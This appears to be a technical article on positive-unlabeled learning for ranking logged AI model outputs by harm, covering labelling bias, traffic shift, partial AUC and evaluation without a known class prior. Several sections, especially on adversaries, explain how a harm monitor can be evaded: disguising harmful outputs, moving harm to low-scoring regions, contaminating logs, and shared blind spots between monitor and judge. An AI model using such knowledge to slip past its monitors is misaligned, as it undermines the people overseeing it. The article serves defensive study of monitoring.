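| CIFAR-10-H | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.581 | 0.511 | 0.478 |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 0.829 | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.824 | 0.782 |

The confidence method was best, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, on all eight datasets, but its average lead over the uncorrected ranker was only 0.008. One reason may be that most of these are image datasets whose classes barely overlap. An image that looks like an even digit has almost no chance of being an odd one, so a 7 has a higher product e(x)η(x) than any even digit, even if 7s are rarely labelled. The uncorrected ranker's target therefore already places odd digits above even ones. The harder problem in the three-group example, where a mostly benign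 group outranks a mostly harmful one, rarely occurs in such data.

On seven of the eight datasets, setting all confidences to 1 gave a lower AUC than applying no correction. The drop was relatively large on Diabetes, a health survey in which people with and without the disease often give similar answers. This fits the theory, since constant confidences carry no information where the classes overlap.

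Older methods sometimes scored higher than the confidence method when labels were scarcer. With 5% of the positives labelled, the confidence method reached 0.922 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.931 for the order-preserving method and 0.932 for NPU, an earlier method that uses confidence scores to handle wrong labels. These differences were not significant in Kumagai and colleagues' test. With 15% labelled, the uncorrected ranker led by 0.888 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10.

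They also ran a test in which positives with higher confidence were more likely to be labelled. This labelling preserves the order of harm, so the uncorrected ranker should need no correction. On average, its AUC was within 0.001 of the confidence method's, whereas in the main experiments it was 0.009 lower on the same six datasets. The kind of labelling bias therefore matters more to the uncorrected ranker than whether the labelling is biased at all.

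LBE, an iterative method that estimates the propensities from the data, had a lower AUC than the confidence method on all six main datasets and a lower AUC than the uncorrected ranker on four of them. In these tests, estimating the propensities without outside information often gave worse rankings than ignoring the bias.

### Whether raters or a language model can supply the confidence

Human raters can supply confidence scores by voting. The average of m yes-or-no votes on a borderline case has a standard error of √(0.25/m), which is 0.29 for 3 raters and 0.15 for 11. Kumagai and colleagues added random noise as large as the 11-rater error to their confidence scores. The noisy scores usually gave better results than setting all confidences to 1, but they gave a lower AUC than the uncorrected ranker on four of the six datasets. Reducing the error to 0.05 on borderline cases takes 100 votes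 per case, so the provider's 50 cases would need 5,000 votes, or a week's work at 1,000 votes a day.

The method needs the probability that outputs *with the same features* are harmful, but the raters are voting on particular outputs that staff have already confirmed as harmful. Most raters will agree with staff, so the scores will bunch near 1. This happened on CIFAR-10-H, where the average confidence was close to 1 and the scores made no difference. The provider might get more useful answers by having raters judge similar outputs from the log, although this takes more reading.

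Kumagai and colleagues list language models as possible sources of confidence scores, but they tested only trained classifiers and human votes. A language-model judge suits the method well in one respect, because its scores can be overconfident as long as they are in the right order. But the order must be right across different kinds of harm, so a judge that consistently scores rude jokes above wrong medical doses is unsuitable even if it orders the jokes perfectly.

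If the provider can afford to have the judge score the whole log, it could also rank the log directly by those scores, since the ideal ranker would only reproduce their order. The experiments don't compare the method with ranking items directly by the classifier that supplied the confidence scores. The method makes most sense when confidence scores are expensive to obtain, as they are from panels of experts.

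Whether the correction works also depends on why some harm has a low propensity. Suppose the reviewers seldom catch wrong doses because they seldom open medical conversations. A judge who knows medicine gives group B a confidence of 0.9, and the weights restore it to first place. Now suppose the reviewers open those conversations but miss the errors. If the judge misses them too and gives group B a confidence of 0.04, below group C's 0.05, the ranker learns the order A, C, B, as it would have without the correction.

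*Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates whether an item reaches a user from how the user judges it. The learner also has a record of which items reached someone. A provider could keep such a record by logging every output that a reviewer opens. This would help with harmful outputs that nobody looked at, but a harmful output that a reviewer read and passed would still count as benign.

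Shared blind spots are most serious when a safety monitor selects the outputs that staff check. If the monitor never flags a kind of harm, the propensity for that harm is zero, and a judge has no confirmed cases of it to score. Adding a judge built on the same model would not help. The provider would need confirmed cases from a source with different blind spots, such as expert readers or a random sample of the log. A random sample makes the propensity constant if its readers recognise all kinds of harm equally well. However, if one output in a thousand is harmful, finding 50 cases would take about 50 days.

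## When the traffic changes or an adversary shapes it

Uneven labelling can make the confirmed cases unrepresentative from the start. They can also become unrepresentative as traffic changes, because a ranker trained on last year's data has to rank this year's outputs. The size of the problem depends on which part of the traffic has changed, and an update that suits one kind of change can make the ranking worse under another.

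In this section, the "old" period is when staff confirmed the 50 cases, and the "new" period is when the provider uses the ranker. A prime marks the new period, so π′ is the new share of harm.

| What changes | What has to stay the same | Data for updating the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| The share of harm | What harmful and benign outputs look like | None |
| Benign outputs | What harmful outputs look like | Old confirmed cases, new log |
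| Harmful outputs | What benign outputs look like | Old confirmed cases, old log, new log, old π |
| The mix of inputs | The probability that a given output is harmful | Old confirmed cases, old log, new log |

### When only the share of harm changes

The AUC does not depend on the share of harm. If harmful outputs become twice as common but look the same, the likelihood ratio of every output stays the same, so the old ranking is still the best one. The review team finds nearly twice as many harmful outputs among the thousand it reviews each day.

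In *Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025) used four image datasets to train an ordinary PU ranker on data with 1% positives and test it on data with 1%, 5% or 10% positives. Its AUC varied by less than 0.02 on each dataset.

The PU AUC of a good ranker falls as harm becomes more common, so a provider tracking PU AUC could mistake a rise in harm for a decline in the ranker. A yes-or-no classifier also needs a new cutoff when the share of harmful outputs changes. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* (2021) handles this by learning a density ratio that does not depend on π. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that AUC can be read as an average of accuracy over different class priors, so AUC suits a provider that cannot predict π′.

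In practice, the share of harmful outputs seldom changes without the mix of harms changing too. The share usually rises because one kind of harm has become more common.

### When benign traffic changes

If harmful outputs look the same as before but benign ones have changed, the old confirmed cases are still a fair sample of harmful outputs, and only the log is out of date. The provider can then do ordinary PU learning with its old cases and a new log, without new labels or knowledge of π or π′. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues derive this result for ranking in *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift* (2024). Sakai and Shimizu had already pointed it out for classification in *Covariate Shift Adaptation on Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019).

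The earlier example with three kinds of output shows how a new log can help when traffic changes. Half of harmful outputs were everyday advice, 30% were code and 20% were laboratory protocols. Suppose the provider launches a coding assistant, and code rises from 29.9% to 59.9% of benign outputs while advice falls from 70% to 40%. The likelihood ratio for code falls from 1.003 to 0.50, while the ratio for advice rises from 0.71 to 1.25. The old ranker still puts code above advice, and its AUC on the new traffic is 0.51. Ranking advice above code raises the AUC to 0.69. A few hundred items from the new log would be enough to show that most of the traffic is now code.

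A provider that logs its traffic has all the data this requires, but the assumption is harder to satisfy. A coding assistant will probably produce new kinds of harmful code that the old cases do not include. If the provider has replaced its model, the ranker may learn to recognise the old model's style instead of harm. The provider could partly remedy this by running the prompts behind the 50 cases through the new model and having staff check the outputs. Staff would have only 50 outputs to read, but the check would miss any harm that only the new model produces.

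### When harmful outputs change

New kinds of harm are a more difficult problem, because the provider has labels only for the old kinds. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, showed that learning is still possible if benign outputs stay the same. The new harmful outputs can even have nothing in common with the old ones. Their two-step method works as follows:

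1. Train a PU classifier on the old confirmed cases and the old log. For each item in the old log, it estimates the probability that the item is benign.
2. Weight the old log by these probabilities, so that it stands in for a set of benign outputs.
3. Train a second classifier to separate the new log from this benign set. Whatever is more common in the new log than benign traffic can explain must be harmful.

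They also propose a method that does all of this in a single formula. Both versions classify rather than rank, and require the values of both π and π′.

In one of their tests, the positives were handwritten odd digits. The labelled ones were all 7s and 9s, while the new data contained every odd digit. Their three adaptive methods misclassified between 7.1% and 9.4% of the new images, compared with 35.1% for a standard PU classifier and 2.8% for one trained on labelled new data. When the data had not changed, though, the adaptive methods did worse than the standard classifier, misclassifying 10% or more of the images compared with its 5.5%.

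Their study of spam is closer to the provider's situation, since spammers change their messages to get past filters. The training emails came from a 2005 collection and the test emails from a 2007 one. The legitimate emails had also changed, from mostly Enron company emails to mostly emails from a university server, so the main assumption was false. Their methods misclassified 25% to 33% of the emails, compared with 35% to 41% for older PU methods and 0.6% for a classifier trained on labelled 2007 emails.

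The 2024 method of Kumagai and colleagues applies the same idea to ranking and does not need π′. Let G be the probability that a random item of the new log scores above a random benign output. By the same reasoning as for the PU AUC,

G = π′ · AUC′ + (1 − π′)/2.

The ranker with the highest G also has the highest AUC on the new traffic. The provider has no benign outputs to compare with, but it can subtract the old harmful ones from the old log:

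G = [Pr(new log item above old log item) − π · Pr(new log item above old confirmed case)] / (1 − π).

This requires only a rough estimate of the old class prior π. For the provider, the second term has a weight of one in a thousand. In the paper's experiments, π was 0.1, and replacing it with estimates between 0.077 and 0.146 changed the AUC by at most about 0.02.

The experiments used 10 labelled positives, an old log of 5,000 items and a new log of 5,000 items that again included new types of positive. The table compares the method with an ordinary PU ranker trained only on the old data.

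| Dataset | Comparing logs, π′ = 0.1 | Old data only, π′ = 0.1 | Comparing logs, π′ = 0.3 | Old data only, π′ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.723 | 0.801 | 0.902 | 0.800 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.787 | 0.937 | 0.960 | 0.938 |
| SVHN | 0.554 | 0.518 | 0.736 | 0.518 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.874 | 0.750 |

Comparing the logs gave a higher AUC than the ordinary ranker on all four datasets when 30% of the new log was positive, but a lower AUC on three of them when 10% was. Kumagai and colleagues count their method as best or statistically tied for best in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, each comparison rests on eight runs whose AUCs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.09 on MNIST, so even large gaps count as ties. The method did better when the old log contained fewer positives. With 1% positives in the old log and 10% in the new one, it beat the ordinary ranker on all four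 datasets.

Enlarging the new log also helped more than it does in ordinary PU learning. On CIFAR-10, increasing it from 100 to 5,000 items raised the average AUC from 0.683 to 0.809. The gain continues even when the log is more than ten times the number of confirmed cases, because the log is the only source of information about new harm in this setting.

### Why rare harm defeats the comparison of logs

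The formula for G can be rewritten as G − 1/2 = π′ · (AUC′ − 1/2), which multiplies the ranker's margin over chance by π′, the new share of harm. For the provider, a perfect ranker would have a G of 0.5005, and one no better than chance would have a G of 0.5.

Sampling error is large by comparison. When two logs of n items each are nearly alike, the estimate of G has a standard error of about √(1/(6n)). For the 5,000-item logs in the experiments, this is 0.0058, well below a perfect ranker's margin of at least 0.05. With 5 million items in each log, the standard error is 0.00018, so the provider could barely distinguish a perfect ranker from a useless one. It could not reliably distinguish an AUC of 0.9 from one of 0.8, because the corresponding values of G differ by only 0.0001.

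The 2025 experiments on the share of harm tested this method and confirm the problem. The new logs had 3,000 items, of which 1% were positive, so the standard error, about 0.007, was larger than a perfect ranker's margin of 0.005. The method's AUC was 0.562 on MNIST, 0.499 on SVHN and 0.519 on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary PU ranker reached 0.938, 0.642 and 0.867. The positives had not changed in this test, so the old labels were still good.

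Small changes in benign traffic damage the ranking even more. Suppose 1% of the new log consists of a new kind of benign output. These 50,000 outputs would outnumber the harmful ones ten to one, and the method would rank them at the top because they are more common than before. To avoid this, benign traffic would have to stay fixed to well within one part in a thousand, which is unlikely for a product that changes every month.

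### When the mix of inputs changes

Users may ask about different things while the meaning of harm stays the same. If medical questions go from 2% of traffic to 20%, a given medical answer is exactly as likely to be harmful as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Both harmful and benign outputs change, but they change together, through the ratio

w(x) = p′(x) / p(x),

which is how much more common outputs with features x are in the new traffic. Here w is 10 for medical answers and 0.82 for everything else.

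Since each output keeps its probability of harm, the best possible order does not change either. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the old ranker would need no update for any kind of output that the old traffic contained. Real rankers make mistakes, and reweighting the training data makes them concentrate on avoiding mistakes where there is now more traffic. Sakai and Shimizu introduced such weights for PU classification. The 2025 method of Kumagai and colleagues uses them for ranking, in two ways:

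- It compares old confirmed cases x with old log items x′ and gives each pair the weight w(x) · w(x′).
- It compares old confirmed cases x with new log items and gives each pair the weight w(x). The new items need no weight because they already have the right mix.

Training minimises a weighted average of the losses from the two comparisons, neither of which requires π or π′. Some pairs contain two harmful outputs, but swapping them doesn't change the pair's weight, so with a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid these pairs still add only a constant.

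The provider can estimate w by comparing the two logs, provided it has kept the old one. The weights become extreme for outputs that were rare in the old traffic, so the method replaces w with

p′(x) / (αp′(x) + (1 − α)p(x)),

which never exceeds 1/α, where α is a setting between 0 and 1.

The experiments used 50 labelled positives, as many as the provider has, and logs of 3,000 items. Most of the old images came from one group of classes, and most of the new ones came from the other classes. The table shows the AUC when 1% of the items were positive.

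| Dataset | Reweighted | Old cases and new log, no weights | Old cases and old log | Comparing logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.402 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.925 | 0.912 | 0.920 | 0.634 |
| SVHN | 0.715 | 0.724 | 0.548 | 0.236 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.364 |

The 2024 method, which compares logs, did worse than guessing on three datasets. Benign images had changed too, and the method ranked whatever was new at the top, including those images. The reweighted ranker did well, but most of its advantage over a ranker trained on the old data came from SVHN, where replacing the old log with the new one worked slightly better. On the other three datasets, including the tests with 5% and 10% positives, reweighting raised the AUC by 0.009 on average. It also did no harm when nothing had changed, so it is a safer choice than comparing logs.

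Reweighting does not add new cases. If only 1 of the 50 confirmed cases is medical, that case gets a weight of 10 and the others get 0.82 each. A common measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², then falls from 50 to 19, and everything the ranker learns about harmful medical answers still comes from one example.

### When the provider cannot tell which change has occurred

Comparing two logs can show that traffic has changed. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses PU learning to detect shifted images in an unlabelled mixture, though half of the images in its mixtures were shifted. But this comparison cannot show whether the new outputs are harmful. If a new kind of output makes up 0.05% of the new log, it could be half of all the harm or harmless, and both explanations fit the data equally well. This is why Hammoudeh and Lowd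 say that nothing can be learned without further data or assumptions when both classes change freely.

A few new labels make it possible to adapt a classifier to changed traffic. *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) handles any kind of change, using the old PU data with a few positives and some unlabelled data from the new period. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) extends this to pairs of unlabelled sets with different shares of positives. That would allow for mistakes among the confirmed cases, but the method assumes that the shares are known. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Augmented Classes* (2022) handles classes that were absent from the original training data, but it also needs data that contain them.

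A provider would have new cases, since reports keep coming in and reviewers keep reading outputs. But the reviewers read the outputs that the old ranker puts first. If it gives a new kind of harm low scores, they will not open those outputs, and the new cases will look much like the old ones.

### The highest AUC that any ranker can reach

The changes described so far could all have been accidental. An adversary who wants harmful outputs to go unnoticed can also make them resemble benign ones, which limits how well any ranker can do.

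Let V be the total variation distance between harmful and benign outputs. This is the largest possible difference between the share of harmful outputs and the share of benign outputs that fall in the same set. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The outputs above a ranker's cutoff are one such set, so at every cutoff the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate f by at most V:

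true positive rate ≤ min(1, f + V).

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, so it is at most the area under this limit. The limit rises from V to 1 as f goes from 0 to 1 − V, and stays at 1 after that. The two parts have areas of (1 − V)(1 + V)/2 and V, which gives

AUC ≤ (1 − V²)/2 + V = 1/2 + V − V²/2.

The ceiling on AUC is 0.875 when V is 0.5 and 0.68 when V is 0.2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same expression for the best possible detector of machine-written text, but strictly it is an upper limit, which the best ranker may not reach. The best ranker's AUC is always at least (1 + V)/2, or 0.6 when V is 0.2. In the example with advice, code and laboratory protocols, before the coding assistant, V was 0.2 and the best AUC was 0.63, between the two limits.

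Neither more unlabelled data nor more confirmed cases can raise the ceiling, because V depends on the outputs and the information available to the ranker, not on how much the provider knows about the outputs. The ranker in the example used only the kind of output. One that also used the text might detect a much larger difference between harmful and benign laboratory protocols. Adding a feature can never reduce V, although with 50 cases it can make the best ranking harder to learn.

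Judging several outputs together can also increase V. Suppose the provider ranks accounts instead of outputs, and each account has either ten harmful outputs or ten benign ones, all drawn independently. At least one laboratory protocol appears in 89% of the harmful accounts and 1% of the benign ones. V is then at least 0.88, so the best AUC is at least 0.94. The gain is smaller if only a few of an account's outputs are harmful.

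### What an adversary can change

If a share a of harmful outputs becomes indistinguishable from benign ones and the rest stay the same, V and the ranker's AUC margin over 0.5 are both multiplied by 1 − a. When a is one half, an AUC of 0.9 falls to 0.7. Only new features, not new labels, can help with the disguised half. The disguise presumably has limits, because an output has to keep whatever makes it harmful. Features that capture the harmful content should therefore remain more reliable than features of style or wording, which can change while the harm stays the same.

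**Rarely confirmed harms.** The AUC also falls from 0.9 to 0.7 if half of the harm moves to kinds that the ranker scores like random benign outputs. These kinds may be easy to tell from benign traffic, so V can stay high, and a few confirmed cases would be enough to start correcting the ranking. If nobody confirms any, the PU AUC would stay at about 0.9 and not show the drop, because it is computed only from confirmed cases. The confidence scores of Kumagai and colleagues do not help without confirmed cases of these harms.

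A few extra harmful outputs in the log do little damage if they resemble the rest of the harm, because they raise π only slightly. Contamination damages the ranking more if it makes one kind of harm look like ordinary traffic. An ideal PU ranker sorts outputs by the ratio of their kind's share of the confirmed cases to its share of the log. For a kind that makes up 2% of the confirmed cases and 0.012% of the log, this ratio is 167. If its share of the log rose to 1%, the ratio would drop to 2. A provider can reduce this risk by limiting how much any one source contributes to the training log and by keeping older logs for comparison.

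A false report can do far more damage than a false log item because there are so few confirmed cases. Staff check reports before counting them as confirmed, which should stop most false ones. But genuine reports can still over-represent one kind of harm. If 50 genuine reports of insults arrived together, all of them would pass, and the other kinds of harm would lose half their weight in training.

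### Slow drift and deliberate adaptation

Gradual change is easier to live with because the AUC cannot fall faster than the traffic changes. Let d_P be the total variation distance between old and new harmful outputs, and d_N the same for benign outputs. The AUC is an average over pairs of a score between 0 and 1, so replacing a small fraction of one member's distribution can change the average by at most that fraction. For any fixed ranker,

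AUC′ ≥ AUC − d_P − d_N.

If new kinds of output replace 2% of the harmful outputs and 3% of the benign ones, an AUC of 0.9 stays above 0.85. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) derives a bound of this type using the Hellinger distance instead.

The provider can roughly estimate d_N from its logs, which are almost entirely benign, but it can't estimate d_P this way, because replacing every harmful output with something new would change only 0.1% of the log. It is reasonable to assume that d_P is small when nobody is trying to change it, but not when an adversary can move harmful outputs to wherever the ranker's scores are lowest. A fixed ranker's AUC could then fall below one half.

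| Guarantee | Slow drift | Deliberate adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC falls by at most d_P + d_N | Useful while both are small | True, but d_P can be close to 1 |
| A new log is enough | Roughly true if harmful outputs change little | Fails, because the old cases are out of date |
| Reweighting corrects the mix | Roughly true for outputs the old traffic contained | Fails if harm moves to outputs that used to be benign |
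| Comparing logs reveals new harm | Fails once benign traffic drifts | Holds if benign traffic is fixed, but the signal is weak when harm is rare |
| AUC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2 | Holds for the current V | Holds, but the adversary can lower V |

Comparing logs is the only one of the three updating methods designed for an adversary, but ordinary drift in benign traffic is enough to make it fail. For slow drift, regularly replacing the log and reweighting the old cases takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. The provider needs new confirmed cases if an adversary is deliberately adapting.

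Adding new cases also means deciding when to drop old ones. If the 50 cases arrived evenly over a year, keeping only the last three months leaves 12 or 13. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the measured PU AUC doubles, from 0.021 to 0.042. Under slow drift, the older cases are probably worth keeping unless harmful outputs have changed by more than a few per cent. When an adversary has abandoned the old kinds of harm, even 50 old cases provide little information about the new kinds, but dropping them all would leave the ranker unprepared if the old kinds came back.

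## Rare harm, review budgets and measurement without confirmed benign outputs

Even when the confirmed cases are representative and traffic is stable, a ranker can have a very high AUC and still be useless to reviewers. Suppose a log holds 10 million outputs, 100 of them harmful, and the review team can read 1,000 a day. Ranker X puts every harmful output just below the top 1% of benign ones. Ranker Y puts 98 harmful outputs at the very top and the other two at random positions.

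Both rankers have an AUC of 0.99. X ranks every harmful output above 99% of benign outputs. Y ranks 98 of the 100 harmful outputs above all benign outputs and the other two above half of them on average, so its AUC is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. But a team using X would read benign outputs for about 100 days before it reached a harmful one, while a team using Y would find 98 harmful outputs on the first day. The PU AUC is also the same for both rankers, because it depends only on the AUC and π.

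### Partial AUC

The partial AUC counts only a chosen part of the ROC curve. For false positive rates between α and β, it is

partial AUC(α, β) = (area under the ROC curve between α and β) / (β − α).

This is the probability that a random harmful output scores above a random benign one, when the benign output is drawn from the top fraction β of benign outputs by score, excluding the top fraction α. With α at 0 and β at 1, it is the ordinary AUC.

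| | Ranker X | Ranker Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Partial AUC, top 20% of benign outputs | 0.95 | 0.982 |
| Partial AUC, top 10% | 0.90 | 0.981 |
| Partial AUC, top 1% | 0 | 0.980 |
| Harmful outputs in the top 1,000 | 0 | 98 |

Partial AUC reveals the problem with X only if the band is narrow. X still gets 0.95 on the top 20%, but the team reads only the top 0.01% of this log. Partial AUCs also have a different baseline from the 0.5 of a full AUC. When α is 0, a ranker that guesses at random gets β/2, which is 0.1 for the top 20%.

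### Training for partial AUC without benign labels

To compute a partial AUC, the provider has to know which score cuts off the top β of benign outputs, and it has no confirmed benign outputs. In October 2026, Kumagai and colleagues showed in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* how to find this score from confirmed cases and a log. As in the error-rate formula, the share of the log that scores above a cutoff t is q(t) = π · TPR(t) + (1 − π) · FPR(t), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Rearranging gives

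FPR(t) = (q(t) − π · TPR(t)) / (1 − π).

The log supplies q(t) and the confirmed cases supply TPR(t), but the provider has to supply π. The same substitution turns the partial AUC into

partial AUC(α, β) = (U − π · P) / ((β − α)(1 − π)).

Here U is the probability that a random log item falls in the band and a random confirmed case scores above it. P is the same probability with a second confirmed case in place of the log item.

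For the full AUC, P is one half for every ranker, so the provider can ignore it when comparing rankers. In a band, P varies. It is 0 if all harmful outputs score above the band and one half if they all fall inside it. The provider therefore needs the class prior, which the full AUC did not require, for both the cutoffs and the correction.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw 50 confirmed cases and 1,000 log items at random and score them.
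2. Find the two cutoffs. The estimated false positive rate is 1 below the lowest score. Going up through the scores, it falls at each log item and rises at each confirmed case. The cutoff for β is the lowest score at which the estimate is no more than β, and the cutoff for α follows the same rule.
3. Compute the partial AUC, with a sigmoid in place of the yes-or-no comparison of scores.
4. Adjust the ranker to increase it, treating the cutoffs as fixed.

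The cutoffs are least accurate at the top of the list. On Fashion-MNIST with 30 labelled positives, about 3% of negatives scored above a cutoff that none should have exceeded, and on cod-rna about 6% did. Training leaves out everything above this cutoff, so it excluded the highest-scoring negatives, which reviewers would see first. More labelled positives reduced the error. A provider that cares about the very top of the list could drop the upper cutoff when α is 0.

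Batches of 1,000 log items are also too small to locate a cutoff at the top 0.01%, so the provider would need much larger ones.

### How well it works

An earlier method, from Iwata, Fujino and Ueda's *Semi-Supervised Learning for Maximizing the Partial AUC* (2020), avoids the correction by guessing which unlabelled items are negative. It approximates the partial AUC from positives and unlabelled items, and combines this with estimates that use labelled negatives. According to Kumagai and colleagues, the approximation sorts the unlabelled items by their current scores and treats those within a chosen range of ranks as negatives. Kumagai and colleagues checked this guess on eight datasets in which 10% of unlabelled items were positive. On seven of them, the supposed negatives contained more positives than a random selection would have, and on cod-rna 22% of the supposed negatives were positive.

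The main experiments used the same eight datasets, with 30, 50 or 100 labelled positives and 5,000 unlabelled items. The table shows the partial AUC for the top 20%, averaged over all eight datasets. "Log as benign" maximises the partial AUC but treats every unlabelled item as negative, and "full AUC" is an ordinary PU ranker. Neither uses π in training.

| π | New method | Iwata and colleagues | Log as benign | Full AUC |
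|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.674 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.644 |
| 0.1 | 0.634 | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.611 |
| 0.2 | 0.602 | 0.581 | 0.524 | 0.581 |
| 0.3 | 0.566 | 0.521 | 0.451 | 0.551 |

The new method had the highest average at every prior, but at a prior of 1% it was barely better than treating the log as benign. All three methods trained for partial AUC still beat the full AUC ranker by about 0.03 at that prior.

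Two other datasets fit this pattern. In Mammography, where 2.3% of items are positive, the new method, the heuristic and the log-as-benign method scored between 0.780 and 0.786 on the top 10%, while the full AUC ranker scored 0.754. In Online-shoppers, where 15.5% of browsing sessions end in a purchase, the new method scored 0.329, the heuristic 0.308 and the log-as-benign method 0.226.

π can still matter when harm is rare, depending on its size relative to the width of the band. In the 1% test, the band was 20 times as wide as π. For the provider in the earlier examples, π is 0.1% and the budget covers only 0.02% of the log, so a good ranker could fill the whole budget with harmful outputs.

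### When π is wrong

If the provider uses an estimate π̂ in place of π, its estimated false positive rate is off by

(π − π̂) / (1 − π̂) · (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the true positive rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 0.01% at the cutoff for the top 1,000. If the provider takes π to be 0.002 when it is actually 0.001, the estimated false positive rate falls to about zero.

Errors in π matter less when the band is wide. Kumagai and colleagues estimated π from the data on eight datasets where the true value was 0.2, and their estimates ranged from 0.096 to 0.382. Using these estimates instead of the true value lowered the average partial AUC for the top 20% only from 0.602 to 0.599. Their theoretical limit on the error in the partial AUC is 3|π̂ − π| / ((β − α)(1 − π̂)). For a band of 0.02% and a guess of 0.002, this limit is 15, which is uninformative because the partial AUC cannot exceed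 1.

A team with a fixed review budget does not need to know π. The partial AUC needs π because it fixes the share of benign outputs above the cutoff, whereas a budget fixes the share of the whole log. The number of harmful outputs in a ranker's top 1,000 is its true positive rate at that cutoff times the total number of harmful outputs. That total is the same for every ranker, so the ranker with the highest true positive rate there finds the most harmful outputs, whatever π is. Treating the log as benign and maximising the partial AUC over its top 0.02% amounts to maximising the average true positive rate over all budgets up to 1,000.

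### What the provider can measure without π

Suppose staff confirm 50 more cases and keep them out of training. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that if known positives are a random sample of all positives, both should be spread over the ranking in the same way. The provider can therefore estimate the true positive rate in the top k, usually called recall, as

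recall = (held-out cases that score above the k-th log item) / (all held-out cases).

It can also compute the lift, which is how many times more harm the team finds by reading the top k than by reading k outputs at random:

lift = recall / (k / n_U).

We would expect Ranker X to place about 0 of the 50 cases in its top 1,000 and Ranker Y about 49, so even this small sample would show the difference that the AUC does not show.

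Precision, the share of the top k that is harmful, does depend on π. Jain and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

precision = π · lift.

Suppose 5 of the provider's 50 held-out cases score above the 1,000th log item, so recall is 10% and the lift is 0.1/0.0002 = 500. Suppose also that the PU AUC is 0.95. The table shows the results for three values of π.

| Assumed π | Precision in the top 1,000 | False positive rate | AUC |
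|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 25% | 0.015% | 0.9502 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.010% | 0.9505 |
| 0.002 | 100% | 0 | 0.9509 |

The same measurements could come from a review team that wastes three quarters of its time or from one that wastes none, and the AUC barely changes between the two.

Benign outputs mislabelled as harmful among the held-out cases lower the measured recall. If 5 of the 50 cases were randomly selected benign outputs, Jain and colleagues' correction would raise the estimate from 10% to 11.1%.

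### Corrections that use an estimated prior

Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on twelve datasets, using up to 1,000 labelled positives and 10,000 unlabelled items. The corrections worked well with the true prior. In a dataset of bank customers, 9.5% of them positive, the PU AUC was 0.042 too low, and correcting it reduced the error to 0.007. With estimates of the prior and the share of wrong labels, the error grew to 0.088 or 0.115, depending on the version of the correction. The error in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at different levels of recall, rose more, from 0.158 without correction to 0.382.

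On Landsat, a satellite dataset with a similar prior, the estimates were much better, and the correction reduced the AUC error from 0.048 to between 0.005 and 0.015. The provider's PU AUC needs almost no correction, so correcting it with a poor estimate could only make it less accurate.

If the provider knows a range for π, it can report a range for precision. Claesen and colleagues do this for whole curves, using priors from 20% below the true value to 20% above it. In their test on forest cover data with 1,000 known positives, the bounds were close to the true curves, though wider for precision than for the ROC curve.

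They also claim that changing the assumed prior can reverse which of two models has the higher AUC. In their example, the AUCs are 0.725 and 0.732 at a prior of 0, and 0.755 and 0.747 at a prior of 0.1. These figures conflict with the formula linking PU AUC and AUC, which gives 0.750 and 0.758 at a prior of 0.1 and never changes the order. They are right that parts of the ROC curve move by different amounts, but the total area changes in the same way for every model. Partial AUCs can change order because a different prior moves the cutoffs.

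### How much 50 held-out cases can show

With 5 of 50 held-out cases in the top 1,000, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall is 3.3% to 21.8%, which corresponds to a lift of about 170 to 1,090. Narrowing the recall interval to 3 percentage points either side would take about 380 held-out cases, and a larger log would hardly help.

If none of the 50 held-out cases ranks in the top 1,000, recall could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, or about 290 harmful outputs in a day's reading. Claesen and colleagues use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the known positives to see how much the result varies. It fails here because no resample can include a case from the top 1,000, so the interval shrinks to zero.

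Comparing rankers is also difficult. If a new ranker places ten cases in the top 1,000, including all five that the old one placed there, a sign test on the five additional cases gives a p-value of 0.06, so even doubling the measured recall is not conclusive. Wang and colleagues advise choosing models by a criterion that matches the final measure, which here would be recall in the top 1,000. With 50 cases, the provider might do better to average recall over the top 1,000 and several larger budgets, which is less noisy but matches the final measure slightly less well.

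Measuring a ranker's recall on held-out cases assumes that those cases are a fair sample of the harmful outputs. Cases that staff found by reading the top of the ranker's own list are useless for this, since they would all be at the top.

### Estimating the class prior

The provider cannot estimate π from the same data without further assumptions. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) show in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* that many values of π fit any given log. If π is 0.001, the same log could arise with a π of 0.0005 if 0.05% of benign outputs looked exactly like harmful ones. The data give an upper limit on π but no lower limit above zero.

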